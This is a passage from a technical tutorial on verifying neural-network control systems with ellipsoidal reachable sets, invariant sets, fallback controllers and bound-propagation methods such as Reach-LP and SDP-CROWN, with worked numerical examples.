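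A fitted ellipsoid can be tested by counting how many new independent trajectories leave it. If the stated upper bound on the exit rate is 4 per cent and 12 of 100 new trajectories leave, the bound is almost certainly wrong for current conditions, since a true rate of 4 per cent would produce 12 or more exits less than once in a thousand such tests. If none of the 100 leave, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

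## Reading a safety certificate off the ellipsoids

Once an analyst has an ellipsoid for every step, most safety checks are short calculations with its centre and shape matrix.

### Limits on the state

Speed limits, walls and temperature ceilings usually have the form hᵀx ≤ d, where h is a vector and d a number. The ellipsoid with centre c and shape matrix P satisfies such a limit exactly when

hᵀc + √(hᵀPh) ≤ d

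This follows from writing each point of the ellipsoid as x = c + P^(1/2)s with ‖s‖ ≤ 1, which gives hᵀx = hᵀc + (P^(1/2)h)ᵀs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most ‖P^(1/2)h‖ = √(hᵀPh), and the unit vector s that points along P^(1/2)h attains this value. With the solver's A and b, the same test is −hᵀA⁻¹b + ‖A⁻¹h‖ ≤ d.

Suppose the tilted ellipse from earlier, with c = (3; 1) and P = (2.5 1.5; 1.5 2.5), bounds a position x₁ in metres and a velocity x₂ in metres per second. The largest position is 3 + √2.5 = 4.58, so a limit of 5 metres holds. Suppose the vehicle must also be no further than 7 metres one second from now if it keeps its velocity, which means x₁ + x₂ ≤ 7. With h = (1; 1), the left side of the test is 4 + √8 = 6.83, so this limit holds too. Bounding position and velocity separately gives 4.58 + 2.58 = 7.16, which exceeds the limit. This bound is too high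 because the ellipse does not contain the largest position and the highest velocity together.

Planners often use the test in reverse, subtracting √(hᵀPh) from d and requiring only the planned path to respect the reduced limit. Karam and colleagues tighten limits this way using sets that hold with a chosen probability. They attribute much of the conservatism of ellipsoidal bounds to symmetry, because an ellipsoid tightens opposite limits by the same amount even when errors mostly go one way.

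### Goal regions

A goal test asks whether the final ellipsoid lies inside a target region. If the region is a polytope, the analyst runs the half-space test once for each face, so a box in three dimensions takes six tests. When the region contains the origin and its faces are hᵢᵀx ≤ dᵢ, Karam and colleagues' ratio condenses the tests into one number:

ρ = maxᵢ (hᵢᵀc + √(hᵢᵀPhᵢ)) / dᵢ

The ellipsoid is inside if ρ ≤ 1. The double integrator's goal, for example, is the square where position and velocity are both within 0.25 of zero. An ellipse centred at (0.05, 0) with half-widths 0.15 and 0.1 has ρ = 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, so it would fit even if the square's sides were a fifth shorter.

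In Hu and colleagues' quadrotor experiment, the goal is a box with half-widths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 metres in the three position coordinates. The initial half-widths are 0.05 metres, so to fit inside the box, the final ellipsoid can be at most four times as wide as the initial set in the first coordinate, and less if it is off-centre in that coordinate.

This test requires every trajectory to be in the goal at the same step. If some trajectories are in the goal only at step 8 and others only at step 10, the test fails at both steps even though all of them reach the goal.

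If the goal is also an ellipsoid, the test uses the S-procedure with a single known inequality, so it is exact. The test reduces to P ⪯ G when both ellipsoids have the same centre, where G is the goal's shape matrix.

### Obstacles

An obstacle usually occupies a region of positions, but the ellipsoid also includes velocities, so the analyst first projects it onto position. Keeping the position entries of c and the position block of P gives the exact projection. Using the position block of P⁻¹ instead gives a slice through the centre, which is too small. For the tilted ellipse, the slice has a half-width of 1.26 metres in position, while the projection has a half-width of 1.58 metres.

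To prove that the ellipsoid misses a convex obstacle, it is enough to find one plane between them. For an ellipsoidal obstacle with centre c₂ and shape matrix P₂, a plane with normal w separates the two if

wᵀ(c₂ − c) > √(wᵀPw) + √(wᵀP₂w)

Suppose the tilted ellipse now describes two position coordinates and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred at (5; −1). No vertical or horizontal line separates them, because their centres are only 2 metres apart in each coordinate and their half-widths add up to 2.58. A line with normal w = (1; −1) does separate them, because wᵀx differs by 4 between the centres and by at most √2 between each centre and any point of its shape, and 4 > √2 + √2.

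*Ellipsoid Separation in Data-Dependent Time via Infimal Displacement Vectors* (2026) formulates the search for w as a second-order cone program, a simpler convex program than an SDP. It also handles two collections of ellipsoids at once, so one plane could separate an obstacle from several steps of a tube.

The S-procedure gives a test without w. A point in both ellipsoids would satisfy both of their inequalities, and therefore any weighted average of them:

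λ(x − c)ᵀP⁻¹(x − c) + (1 − λ)(x − c₂)ᵀP₂⁻¹(x − c₂) ≤ 1

With v = c₂ − c, the smallest value of the left side over all x is

m(λ) = vᵀ(P/λ + P₂/(1 − λ))⁻¹v

If m(λ) > 1 for at least one λ between 0 and 1, the ellipsoids have no point in common. In the example, λ = ½ gives m = 8/4 = 2, so they are disjoint. *ANCER* (2021), which certifies image classifiers, searches for λ by minimising the convex function K(λ) = 1 − m(λ). The search can stop at the first negative value of K.

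*Efficient Collision-Avoidance Constraints for Ellipsoidal Obstacles in Optimal Control* (2025) links K(λ) to the Minkowski sum. Setting λ = β/(1 + β) turns the matrix in m(λ) into P(β), the formula for enclosing a sum of ellipsoids. The test therefore checks whether v lies outside one of these enclosures. For each direction, there is a β for which the enclosure touches the true sum, so if the ellipsoids are disjoint, the test can prove it with some λ.

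### Between sampling instants

Hu and colleagues check their limits at steps 0 to N. A real vehicle also moves between steps, usually with its control input held constant, and a discrete-time ellipsoid does not bound its state during those intervals.

In *On Sampling Time and Invariance*, Schutz, Vallon and colleagues (2025) use the example of a double integrator whose position, velocity and control input must all stay within ±10. They computed the largest set of states from which some controller can respect the limits for ever, once with updates every 0.5 seconds and once with updates every 1.5 seconds. The slower controller appeared to be safe from more states only because the 1.5-second calculation ignored violations between updates.

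In the same system, suppose a mass starts at position 9 with velocity 6 and a push of −10. After 0.6 seconds it is at 10.8, beyond the position limit. After 1.5 seconds it is at 6.75 with velocity −9, within every limit.

For a point mass, tightening the position limits accounts for motion between samples. If the acceleration a is constant over a sampling interval T, the position differs from the straight line between its two sampled values by at most |a|T²/8. The quadrotor's pitch and roll limits of 20 degrees cap its horizontal acceleration at 3.57 metres per second squared, and its vertical acceleration is at most 9.81. With T = 0.1 seconds, reducing the position limits by 5 millimetres horizontally and 13 millimetres vertically is therefore enough. The velocity limits need no correction, because velocity changes at a constant rate within each interval and so reaches its extremes at the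 samples.

Obstacles need more care because a vehicle can be on one side of a thin wall at one sample and on the other side at the next. If the same plane, with the same margin, separates the obstacle from the ellipsoids at both ends of an interval, the straight line between the two states stays on the safe side of that plane.

For nonlinear systems, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* encloses the whole motion between samples. The method approximates the solution by a polynomial in time and the starting state, then adds an interval for the error. It guesses this interval and checks the guess by substituting the enclosure into the integral form of the differential equation. If the resulting error lies inside the guessed interval, the enclosure is valid. Otherwise, the method tries a larger interval.

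Schutz and colleagues keep the discrete model but use a finer time step, and require that a constant input keep the next M states inside the set, so a longer hold can shrink the set but not enlarge it. Their robust version adds a disturbance that grows until the next measurement, to cover modelling and discretisation error. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) instead adds a Taylor-based bound on how much a safety function can change between updates.

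### Certificates without a time limit

A tube of N ellipsoids proves nothing about step N + 1. An indefinite certificate needs an invariant set, and an ellipsoid E is invariant when

f(E) ⊆ E

If f(x) lies in the ellipsoid E for every x in E, a system that starts in E stays there. If every state in E also satisfies all the safety limits, the system is safe at every step. With a disturbance w, f(x) + w must lie in E for every x in E and every permitted w.

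A finite tube sometimes yields such a certificate without further optimisation. If the update map doesn't change with time and the ellipsoid at step t fits inside the one at an earlier step s, then the union of the ellipsoids from s to t − 1 is invariant. In the water tank, the levels [0, 2] lead to the certified interval [0, 1.6], which is inside [0, 2], so one step is enough to prove that the level never exceeds 2 metres.

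An analyst can also test a chosen ellipsoid directly, by using its A and b in both the input and output terms of the containment LMI and solving for the multipliers. This test can reject a set that is clearly invariant. Take

f(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5, with x between −1 and 1

The true image is [−0.5, 0.5], which lies well inside [−1, 1], so [−1, 1] is invariant. Certifying this with the LMI requires proving that |y − 0.5| ≤ 1, where y is the neuron's output, so a = 1 and b = −0.5. But as the one-neuron example showed, the basic constraints certify only intervals with a² + b² ≤ 1. Here the sum is 1.25, so they can't certify that [−1, 1] is invariant.

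A larger interval doesn't help. For [−r, r], averaging the inequalities at the input-output pairs (r, r) and (−r, −r) cancels the multiplier terms and leaves 1 + 1/(4r²) ≤ 1, which is false for every r.

Half-space bounds from the same constraints settle the matter at once. They prove y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1, so the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the product constraint y(1 − y) ≥ 0 to the ellipsoidal LMI also works, because

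(y − 0.5)² − 1 + y(1 − y) = −0.75

In higher dimensions, half-space bounds enclose the image in a polytope, and the analyst still has to check that the polytope's corners lie inside the ellipsoid. A box in six dimensions has 64 corners, which is a manageable number to check.

### Making the safe set as large as possible

A smaller ellipsoid is a better bound on a reachable set. But an invariant set inside the safety limits is a region of permitted starting states. A larger region is more useful, so the designer maximises log det P.

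This is a convex problem when the system is linear and the designer also chooses the controller. Let the next state be Fx + Gu with u = Kx, centre the ellipsoid at the origin, and replace the unknown K by Y = KP. The constraints are

(αP (FP + GY)ᵀ; FP + GY P) ⪰ 0

hᵢᵀPhᵢ ≤ dᵢ² for each state limit |hᵢᵀx| ≤ dᵢ

(ūⱼ² Yⱼ; Yⱼᵀ P) ⪰ 0 for each input limit |uⱼ| ≤ ūⱼ

where Yⱼ is row j of Y. By the Schur complement, the first constraint makes xᵀP⁻¹x shrink to at most α times its value at every step. The others are half-space tests for the state and the input. Every constraint is affine in P and Y, and log det P is concave, so a solver can find the largest ellipsoid and then recover K = YP⁻¹.

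For the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u with |x| ≤ 2 and |u| ≤ 0.3, the largest invariant interval at α = 1 is [−1.5, 1.5], and the controller u = −0.2x keeps the state where it is. At α = 0.81, the state must shrink by a tenth per step, which requires u = −0.3x, and the interval is only [−1, 1]. A controller that recovers faster needs a larger input at each state, so it covers fewer states within the input limit.

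*SAFE-MA-RRT* (Esmaeili and Modares, 2025) sets up a similar program without F and G, using recorded inputs and states of a linear system to describe the closed loop. The derivation assumes noise-free data. The printed objective has the wrong sign, since maximising −log det P would shrink the ellipsoid towards a point.

Minimising the volume is right when the goal is instead to bound how far a disturbance can push the state. *LMI-Net* (2026) does this for a linear system under a bounded disturbance by looking for the smallest invariant ellipsoid. For x⁺ = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1 and |x| ≤ 2, the interval [−r, r] is invariant for every r from 0.2 to 2. The state settles into the smallest of these intervals and may start anywhere in the largest.

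Finding the largest set is harder when the neural-network controller is fixed. Written in terms of S = P⁻¹, the containment condition includes τ(1 − xᵀSx), which multiplies the unknowns τ and S. Fixing τ makes the condition an LMI in S, but enlarging the set then means minimising log det S, which is concave. Minimising the trace of S is a convex substitute. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) uses more general sets. It treats the function that defines the set as an unknown and adds a constraint that forces invariance. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) obtains an ellipsoid by linearising around an equilibrium. This requires a smooth map, and a ReLU network is smooth only where no neuron switches.

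### Fallback sets for learned policies

A large invariant ellipsoid also lets an unproven learned policy run with a simple controller in reserve. The policy acts while the state is well inside the ellipsoid, and the reserve controller takes over near the edge. Predictive filters such as UPSi need each plan to end in a similar set.

The handover must happen before the learned policy can push the state out of the safe set. In the scalar example with u = −0.3x and the interval [−1, 1], a bad policy could choose u = 0.3 at any moment. The next state stays in the interval only if 1.2|x| + 0.3 ≤ 1, so the learned policy may act only while |x| ≤ 0.58. From the edge of the interval, the reserve controller needs six steps to return the state to that region.

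Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blend the two controllers instead of switching abruptly. Their method, AutoSafe, computes a safety margin Δ = 1 − xᵀP⁻¹x and applies

u = (1 − λ)·(learned action) + λ·(reserve action)

λ = (e^(p(1−Δ)) − 1)/(eᵖ − 1)

The weight λ rises from 0 at the centre to 1 at the edge, and the learner adjusts p. At a margin of 0.3, λ is 0.59 for p = 1 and 0.22 for p = 5. Cao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. The table gives averages over five training runs for the two hardest:

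| Method | Quadrotor reward | Quadrotor violations | Quadruped reward | Quadruped violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 0.6 | 2,437 | 602 | 1,896 |
| Abrupt switch | 17.5 | 50 | 1,881 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 741 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |

AutoSafe also had no violations on a simulated cart-pole or a blood-glucose task, and it ran on a physical cart-pole at 50 updates a second. The ellipsoid doesn't guarantee these good experimental results, because Cao and colleagues derive it from a linear model and drop the unknown nonlinear part of the dynamics. The abrupt switch uses the same ellipsoid and reserve controller, yet it averaged 50 violations on the quadrotor. In the table's results, AutoSafe hands over completely to the reserve controller at a margin of 0.5. With that threshold set to 0, it averaged one violation per run on both robots.

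Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, address the modelling error directly. When the state reaches the edge of an inner region, their system updates a linear model from the latest measurement and solves for a new controller and ellipsoid on the spot. They assume that the model's error h satisfies hᵀP⁻¹h ≤ κ. With e as the distance from the new target state and V = eᵀP⁻¹e, their LMI then ensures

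V⁺ ≤ αV + (1 + 1/φ)κ

for a chosen φ > 0. With α = 0.8, φ = 1 and κ = 0.02, V falls towards 0.2 or below. If κ is too small for the real robot, the guarantee fails, so the system also monitors the error and tries to compensate.

Mao and colleagues tested six controllers on a simulated quadruped crossing uneven, icy ground. Only the full system and their reserve controller on its own finished without a fall or a collision. The full system took 45 seconds and used 21.7 kilojoules, compared with 56 seconds and 26.8 kilojoules for the reserve controller. On a real quadruped, the learned policy could walk safely without the reserve controller after 20 episodes of 15 seconds each.

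Both designs could use a larger ellipsoid, because they combine the state limits into a single condition, HPHᵀ ⪯ I, where the rows of H are hᵢᵀ/dᵢ. This condition can be stricter than testing each limit separately. For example, with |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1 and |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1.5, the unit disc satisfies all three limits and has area π, but the combined condition allows an area of at most 0.73π.

### What a passed certificate covers

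A finite-horizon certificate proves one conditional statement. If x₀ is in X₀, each next state is exactly f(xₜ) + wₜ, and every wₜ is in W, then the listed limits hold at steps 0 to N. An invariant set extends the conclusion to every later step. If the bound W holds only with some probability, so does the conclusion. The quadrotor proof of Hu and colleagues shows how specific each part is:

| Part | What the proof assumes | What falls outside it |
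|---|---|---|
| Initial set | Within 5 cm in position and 1 cm/s in velocity of one state, as an ellipsoid | A start 6 cm away |
| Horizon | Ten steps of 0.1 seconds | Later steps, and times between samples |
| Model | Linear equations in which pitch and roll change instantly | Delay while the vehicle tilts |
| Disturbance bound | No disturbance | Any wind |
| Solver check | The solver's output satisfies the LMI | Numerical error, for which they describe no separate check |

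The analyst may not need to repeat the whole computation after a change to the system or its requirements. A smaller initial set, a shorter horizon or a smaller disturbance leaves the certificate valid. A new wall or speed limit requires only new tests on the existing ellipsoids. If the network is retrained, even slightly, the analyst has to either recompute the tube from the first step or bound the change in the network's output and treat that change as a disturbance.

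## Finding where accuracy was lost

When a certificate fails but every simulation looks safe, either the simulations missed a dangerous initial state or the ellipsoids are too large. The analyst can measure how oversized the ellipsoids are by comparing them with simulated states, then find the cause with a few more tests.

### Comparing the bound with samples

The analyst should first search harder for a real violation. For a limit hᵀx ≤ d at step t, gradient ascent on hᵀxₜ over the permitted starts x₀ usually finds trajectories closer to the limit than random sampling does. If a trajectory breaks the limit, the system is unsafe, and tightening the bound cannot prove otherwise.

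If none does, the next job is to fit the smallest ellipsoid to the simulated states v at each step:

minimise −log det A subject to ‖Av + b‖ ≤ 1 for every v

This is the log-determinant program of Pantazis and Chong without the slack variables. Every simulated state belongs to the reachable set, so any valid ellipsoid contains all of them and has at least the fitted ellipsoid's volume. The ratio of the SDP ellipsoid's volume to the fitted ellipsoid's is therefore an upper bound on the factor by which a better ellipsoid could reduce the volume. If the ratio is 3, no valid ellipsoid has less than a third of the SDP ellipsoid's volume. In six dimensions, that is a factor of only 3^(1/6) ≈ 1.2 per axis.

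A ratio close to 1 means that the SDP has found nearly the best ellipsoid. A large ratio may only mean that the samples are poor, because random points in many dimensions rarely land near the extremes. In the six-dimensional cube |xᵢ| ≤ 1, the average squared distance from the centre is 2, but at the corners it is 6. The analyst can search for starts that maximise ‖Axₜ + b‖, add any states that fall outside the ellipsoid to the samples, and refit until the search finds no more. At most n(n + 3)/2 of the points (27 for six states) are needed to determine the smallest ellipsoid.

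Everett and colleagues make the same comparison with boxes. They define error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest upright box around the sampled states, minus 1. They measured an error of 207 for Reach-SDP on the double integrator, so the computed set had 208 times the area of that box and was on average about 14 times as wide in each coordinate.

### When no ellipsoid can pass

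Even the minimum-volume ellipsoid around a set can be much wider than the set itself. By John's theorem, if the set is convex and lies in n dimensions, shrinking this ellipsoid towards its centre by a factor of n always makes it fit inside the set. If the set is also symmetric about a point, a factor of √n is enough. The ellipsoid is therefore at most n times as wide as the convex set in any direction, or √n times if the set is symmetric.

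A cube reaches the √n limit. The corners of the cube |xᵢ| ≤ 1 are √n from its centre, and by symmetry its smallest ellipsoid is the ball of that radius. The ball's volume is κₙn^(n/2), compared with 2ⁿ for the cube:

| Number of states | Ball's width along each axis ÷ cube's | Ball's volume ÷ cube's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.57 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 17.4 |
| 12 | 3.46 | about 973 |

So if a six-state system has a box-shaped reachable set and every limit is twice the box's half-width, the minimum-volume ellipsoid fails all of them. Other ellipsoids fail too. An ellipsoid that contains the cube and satisfies |xᵢ| ≤ Lᵢ in every coordinate exists only if

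1/L₁² + … + 1/Lₙ² ≤ 1

With six limits of 2, the sum is 1.5.

For a general set, the analyst can run this test on the samples. Write the unknown ellipsoid as q(x) ≤ 0, with q(x) = xᵀSx + 2sᵀx + r, and look for S, s, r and numbers μᵢ ≥ 1 such that

q(v) ≤ 0 for every sampled state v

q(x) ≥ μᵢ(hᵢᵀx − dᵢ) for every x and every limit i

Wherever q(x) ≤ 0, the second line gives hᵢᵀx ≤ dᵢ, so the ellipsoid lies within the limits. The first line is linear in the unknowns and the second is an LMI, so the problem is a small SDP that doesn't involve the neural network. If it has no solution, no ellipsoid around the reachable set can meet all the limits, so tightening the relaxation would not help.

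Intersecting the ellipsoid with half-spaces tightens the bound. Each half-space comes from the same containment LMI with a linear output term, which bounds hᵀx for one direction h. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* notes that when the safety limits are linear, checking them takes only one such bound per limit. For the cube, twelve half-space bounds reduce the six-dimensional ball to the exact set.

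The half-spaces should also go into the next step's program, because otherwise that step starts from the full ellipsoid. If the analyst has proved l ≤ hᵀx ≤ u, the input term can include (u − hᵀx)(hᵀx − l) ≥ 0, with its own multiplier, alongside the inequality for the ellipsoid.

Half-spaces do not help when the image is bent. Two ReLU neurons can compute |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so a closed loop can send x to (x; |x|), which turns the interval from −1 to 1 into a V. The smallest ellipse around the V is centred at (0; 0.67) and reaches a height of 1.33, although the V stops at 1. An obstacle at (0; 0.8) would lie between the arms. The trajectories would miss it, but every convex set that contains the V also contains that point, so a polytope would fail as well. Cutting the interval at 0 avoids this, because each half maps to a straight segment that misses the obstacle.

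### When the objective ignores the limit

If some ellipsoid around the samples does meet the limits, the minimum-volume objective may be choosing the wrong one, as with the thin ellipse that was small but too long. The fix is to put the limits into the containment program. Using q as the output term, q(Cx + Dz + d) is already affine in S, s and r, so the program no longer needs the Schur complement. The analyst adds the LMIs for the limits, this time with any μᵢ > 0, and minimises −log det S subject to

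(S s; sᵀ r + 1) ⪰ 0

which fixes the scale of q. Unlike the centred constraint described earlier, this version lets the solver choose the centre.

Such a constraint often increases the ellipsoid's volume only modestly. Suppose the reachable set is the six-dimensional cube and the only limit is |x₁| ≤ 1.5. The ball of radius 2.45 exceeds this limit. The smallest ellipsoid that contains the cube and satisfies the limit has a half-width of 1.5 in x₁ and 3 in the other coordinates, and its volume is 69 per cent larger than the ball's.

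The direction that matters at an early step usually differs from the direction of the final limit. In the double integrator without control, the position k seconds from now is p + kv. An ellipse that must tightly bound the position two seconds from now should therefore be narrow in the direction (1; 2), not (1; 0).

For example, suppose the current set is the square |p| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1, on which p + 2v is at most 3. The smallest ellipse containing it is a disc of radius √2, which gives a bound of 3.16 on p + 2v. An ellipse with half-widths of √3 in position and √1.5 in velocity gives a bound of exactly 3 and has only 6 per cent more area. For a general closed loop, we can find the direction to favour by multiplying h by the transposed derivative matrices along a simulated trajectory, from the last step back to the current one.

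### Separating the relaxation gap from accumulation

At a late step, the ratio of the SDP ellipsoid's volume to the fitted ellipsoid's volume includes excess from earlier steps as well as from that step. To isolate the excess from one step, the analyst samples states from the computed ellipsoid R̄ₜ, including states the system cannot reach, applies f once to each, and fits an ellipsoid to the results. The excess from that step is the volume of R̄ₜ₊₁ divided by the volume of this fitted ellipsoid.

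In the water tank, the second minute's certified interval reaches 1.28 metres, the exact image of the first minute's interval reaches 0.98, and the true set reaches 0.83. The second step therefore added a factor of 1.28/0.98 = 1.31, on top of a factor of 0.98/0.83 = 1.18 inherited from the first minute's interval.

Part of the inherited excess may come from the wrapping effect, which is the growth caused by re-enclosing the set at every step, rather than from the relaxation. Running the whole recursion with fitted ellipsoids in place of the SDP isolates the wrapping effect, since it removes the relaxation gap. If the ellipsoids still grow much larger than those fitted to real trajectories, the wrapping effect is the cause.

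When single steps are loose, the neuron bounds are the first thing to check. For example, if two inputs range over the disc of radius 1 centred at (1; 1) and a neuron receives x₁ − x₂, interval arithmetic gives a range of ±2 for its input, but the true range is ±1.41. In a deep network, this error grows from layer to layer. Solving two half-space programs for each undecided neuron tightens its bounds.

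Before computing tighter neuron bounds, the analyst can test whether they would help by rerunning the SDP with the smallest and largest neuron inputs seen in simulation as the bounds. The result is not a valid certificate, because sampled ranges can be too narrow. But valid bounds can't be narrower than the sampled ones, so if the ellipsoid hardly shrinks, tighter neuron bounds won't help much. The next options are then the product constraints described earlier or splitting.

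If the bound on each step is tight but the tube still grows, the simplest remedy is to bound two steps together in one optimization problem. For smooth continuous-time systems, Harapanahalli and Coogan's method chooses the shapes of the bounding sets along the whole trajectory to reduce the final volume.

### Splitting the starting set

Splitting the starting set into cells helps with both bent images and the relaxation gap. The analyst computes a tube for each cell and checks the limits on every tube. The union of the tubes contains the reachable set, and the analyst need not merge them into one ellipsoid.

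In the tank example, the overflow neuron switches at 1 metre, so splitting the starting levels there makes the map affine on each side. Levels from 0 to 1 lead to [0, 0.8], and levels from 1 to 2 lead to [0.8, 1.1]. Their union is the exact interval, [0, 1.1], whereas the program without the split gave [0, 1.6].

The number of cells rises quickly with the number of state variables. In a system with six, dividing each variable's range in half produces 64 cells, and dividing it into quarters produces 4,096. Everett and colleagues use a greedy algorithm to create fewer cells. It simulates the system from random starting states, finds the cell whose computed sets extend furthest beyond the simulated states, and cuts that cell in two. It stops refining a cell once its sets lie within the range of the simulated states at every step.

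When an ellipsoidal starting set is cut in half, the halves are not ellipsoids. Enclosing each half in a new ellipsoid gains little in six dimensions, where the smallest ellipsoid around half a ball has 92 per cent of the ball's volume. It is better to keep the original ellipsoid and add the cut as a half-space constraint with its own multiplier. If the cut follows the plane where a first-layer neuron switches, that neuron also stays in one state throughout each half.

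More detailed approximations of the network help more on smaller cells. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) bounds a closed loop's next state one direction at a time, using the network's curvature as well as its slope. On a six-state quadrotor with a tanh controller, these second-order bounds had the greatest advantage on small cells.

### When model error is the cause

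A quick test is to set the model-error ellipsoid W to zero and recompute the tube. If the certificate then passes, the network analysis is tight enough and the error bound is too large for the limits. If it still fails, more data about the real system will not be enough to make it pass.

The samples in the earlier tests must include the disturbance, or the fitted ellipsoids will be too small and the SDP will look worse than it is. Random disturbances tend to cancel over many steps. For a linear system, the worst disturbance at each step is Wg/√(gᵀWg), where g is the limit's direction carried back to that step. This disturbance is a good choice for nonlinear systems too.

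Some tubes have a separate term for each source of error, which shows how much that source adds to the width. The tube in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, for example, has separate terms for noise and linearisation error. In the one-dimensional example given earlier, linearisation error contributed only 0.01 to the half-width of 0.12, so halving that error would narrow the tube at that step by only 4 per cent.

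If W is the problem, the remedy is a bound that varies with the state, or more measurements where the tube is widest.

### Linear bounds and many cells

If the remedies above are too slow, a cheaper method applied to many cells may give a tighter result than an SDP applied once. Reach-LP, the method of Everett and colleagues, encloses the controller between two affine functions of the state. Substituting these into a linear plant gives a bound mᵀx + k on each coordinate of the next state. Over a box with centre c and half-widths εᵢ, the maximum is

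mᵀc + Σ |mᵢ|εᵢ + k

so the method needs no solver. Everett and colleagues compared it with Reach-SDP over five steps of the double integrator, with and without splitting the starting set into 16 cells:

| Method | Cells | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 1 | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 | 670.26 s | 12 |
| Reach-LP | 1 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP | 16 | 0.263 s | 34 |

With 16 cells, Reach-LP was about 160 times faster than unsplit Reach-SDP and had a sixth of its error. Reach-SDP was still tighter when both methods used the same cells. Much of Reach-LP's speed came from the formula above. The conference version, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, used a linear-programming solver instead, which took 3.3 seconds for 16 cells and gave the same bounds.

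The gap in running time widened with depth. For a controller with ten hidden layers of five neurons each, Reach-SDP took over 800 seconds and unsplit Reach-LP took less than 0.75 seconds. Reach-LP also computed boxes for 12 steps of a noisy six-state quadrotor in 0.11 seconds, and for a space-station model with 270 states in about 25 seconds.

These 2021 results compare only polytopes and boxes. Everett and colleagues note that Reach-SDP can also produce ellipsoids, but they did not test them. The case for splitting is strong with two states, where 16 cells divide each coordinate into four intervals, but weaker with six, where just halving every coordinate would take 64 cells rather than 16.

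The approach has since become easier to apply. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to pass the plant and controller to a general-purpose verifier as one computation graph. The verifier bounds each coordinate of the next state over a box or polytope, and repeating the calculation gives a tube. The wrapping effect still applies because each step starts from a new box or polytope.

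### SDP-CROWN

Bound propagation loses accuracy when its input set is a ball or an ellipsoid, because it replaces each neuron with linear bounds chosen to hold over a box. The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners at distance √n·ρ from its center, so the bounds must also hold at points far outside the ball. In SDP-CROWN, Chiu and colleagues repair this by using an SDP to derive an explicit formula for a better constant term in the bounds.

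Let a layer have inputs x in the ball ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ρ, and suppose we want a linear lower bound on cᵀmax(0, x). For any slope g and any λ > 0,

cᵀmax(0, x) ≥ gᵀx − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ]

φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0)

The slope comes from ordinary bound propagation. The only new unknown is λ, one number per layer, whereas a standard SDP has about n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons.

When the ball is centred at zero and the slopes are those used by bound propagation, the best λ gives a constant term of −ρ‖min(g, 0)‖₂. Bound propagation gives −ρ‖min(g, 0)‖₁, which uses the sum of the entries' absolute values instead of their Euclidean norm. This term can be up to √n times larger in magnitude, a factor of about 5.7 for a layer of 32 neurons and 64 for a layer of 4,096.

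On the unit disc, −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) can be bounded below by a linear function with slope g = (−0.5; −0.5). The constant term of this function is −1 with bound propagation and −0.71 with SDP-CROWN. Minimising the function over the disc then gives lower bounds of −1.71 and −1.41, and the second is the true minimum. A slightly deeper network from Chiu and colleagues computes −|x₁ − x₂| on the disc of radius 1 around (1; 1). Bound propagation gives a lower bound of −2, and SDP-CROWN again gives the true minimum of −1.41.

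Balls fit poorly after a layer that stretches some directions more than others, so the method also accepts axis-aligned ellipsoids. For the unit disc and the weights W = (0.5 0.5; 1.5 −0.5), the exact image is a tilted ellipse of area 3.14. The enclosing ball has area 8.22. Chiu and colleagues' suggested formula gives an axis-aligned ellipse with half-axes of about 0.85 and 1.90 and an area of 5.08. (The half-axes printed with their example, 0.55 and 1.94, cannot be right, since the image extends to 0.71 in the first coordinate.) The axis-aligned box around the image has a smaller area, 4.47, but neither the box nor the axis-aligned ellipse contains the other. A further version of the formula therefore uses their intersection, with one extra multiplier per neuron.

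Chiu and colleagues tested the version for balls on image classifiers. The table gives the share of 200 images for which each method proved that no perturbation of a given Euclidean size changes a correct answer, and the average time per image. The second column gives the share on which a gradient-based attack failed, which is an upper limit on the share any verifier can prove.

| Network | Survived attack | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | α-CROWN | Full SDP |
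|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 100 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 36% (302 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 53% (0.3 h) |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 16% (257 s) | 0% (17 s) | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, 65,546 neurons | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 5% (289 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | too slow |

α-CROWN is ordinary bound propagation with optimised slopes, and β-CROWN adds a search that fixes neurons on or off. On the two convolutional networks, SDP-CROWN was far ahead of both. On the smallest network it was not. β-CROWN certified slightly more images, a variant with cutting planes reached 41 per cent, and the full SDP came within one percentage point of the attack limit.

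Most controllers in this field are smaller than that network, so the full SDP is still the better choice for them if a few minutes per step is acceptable. The results for large networks may also overstate how well SDP-CROWN performs. Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to limit how fast its output can change, and on the largest one, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants alone certified 47.5 per cent of the images in about a second. They did not test a closed loop. To use SDP-CROWN for reachability, an analyst would bound the next state in several directions and intersect the resulting half-spaces.

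### Mixed-integer programs and branch and bound

A mixed-integer linear program can describe a ReLU network exactly, using one binary variable for each neuron whose on-off state is not already determined. It therefore introduces no relaxation gap for the controller and handles bent images correctly within the calculation. However, the search over on-off patterns can grow exponentially with the number of these neurons.

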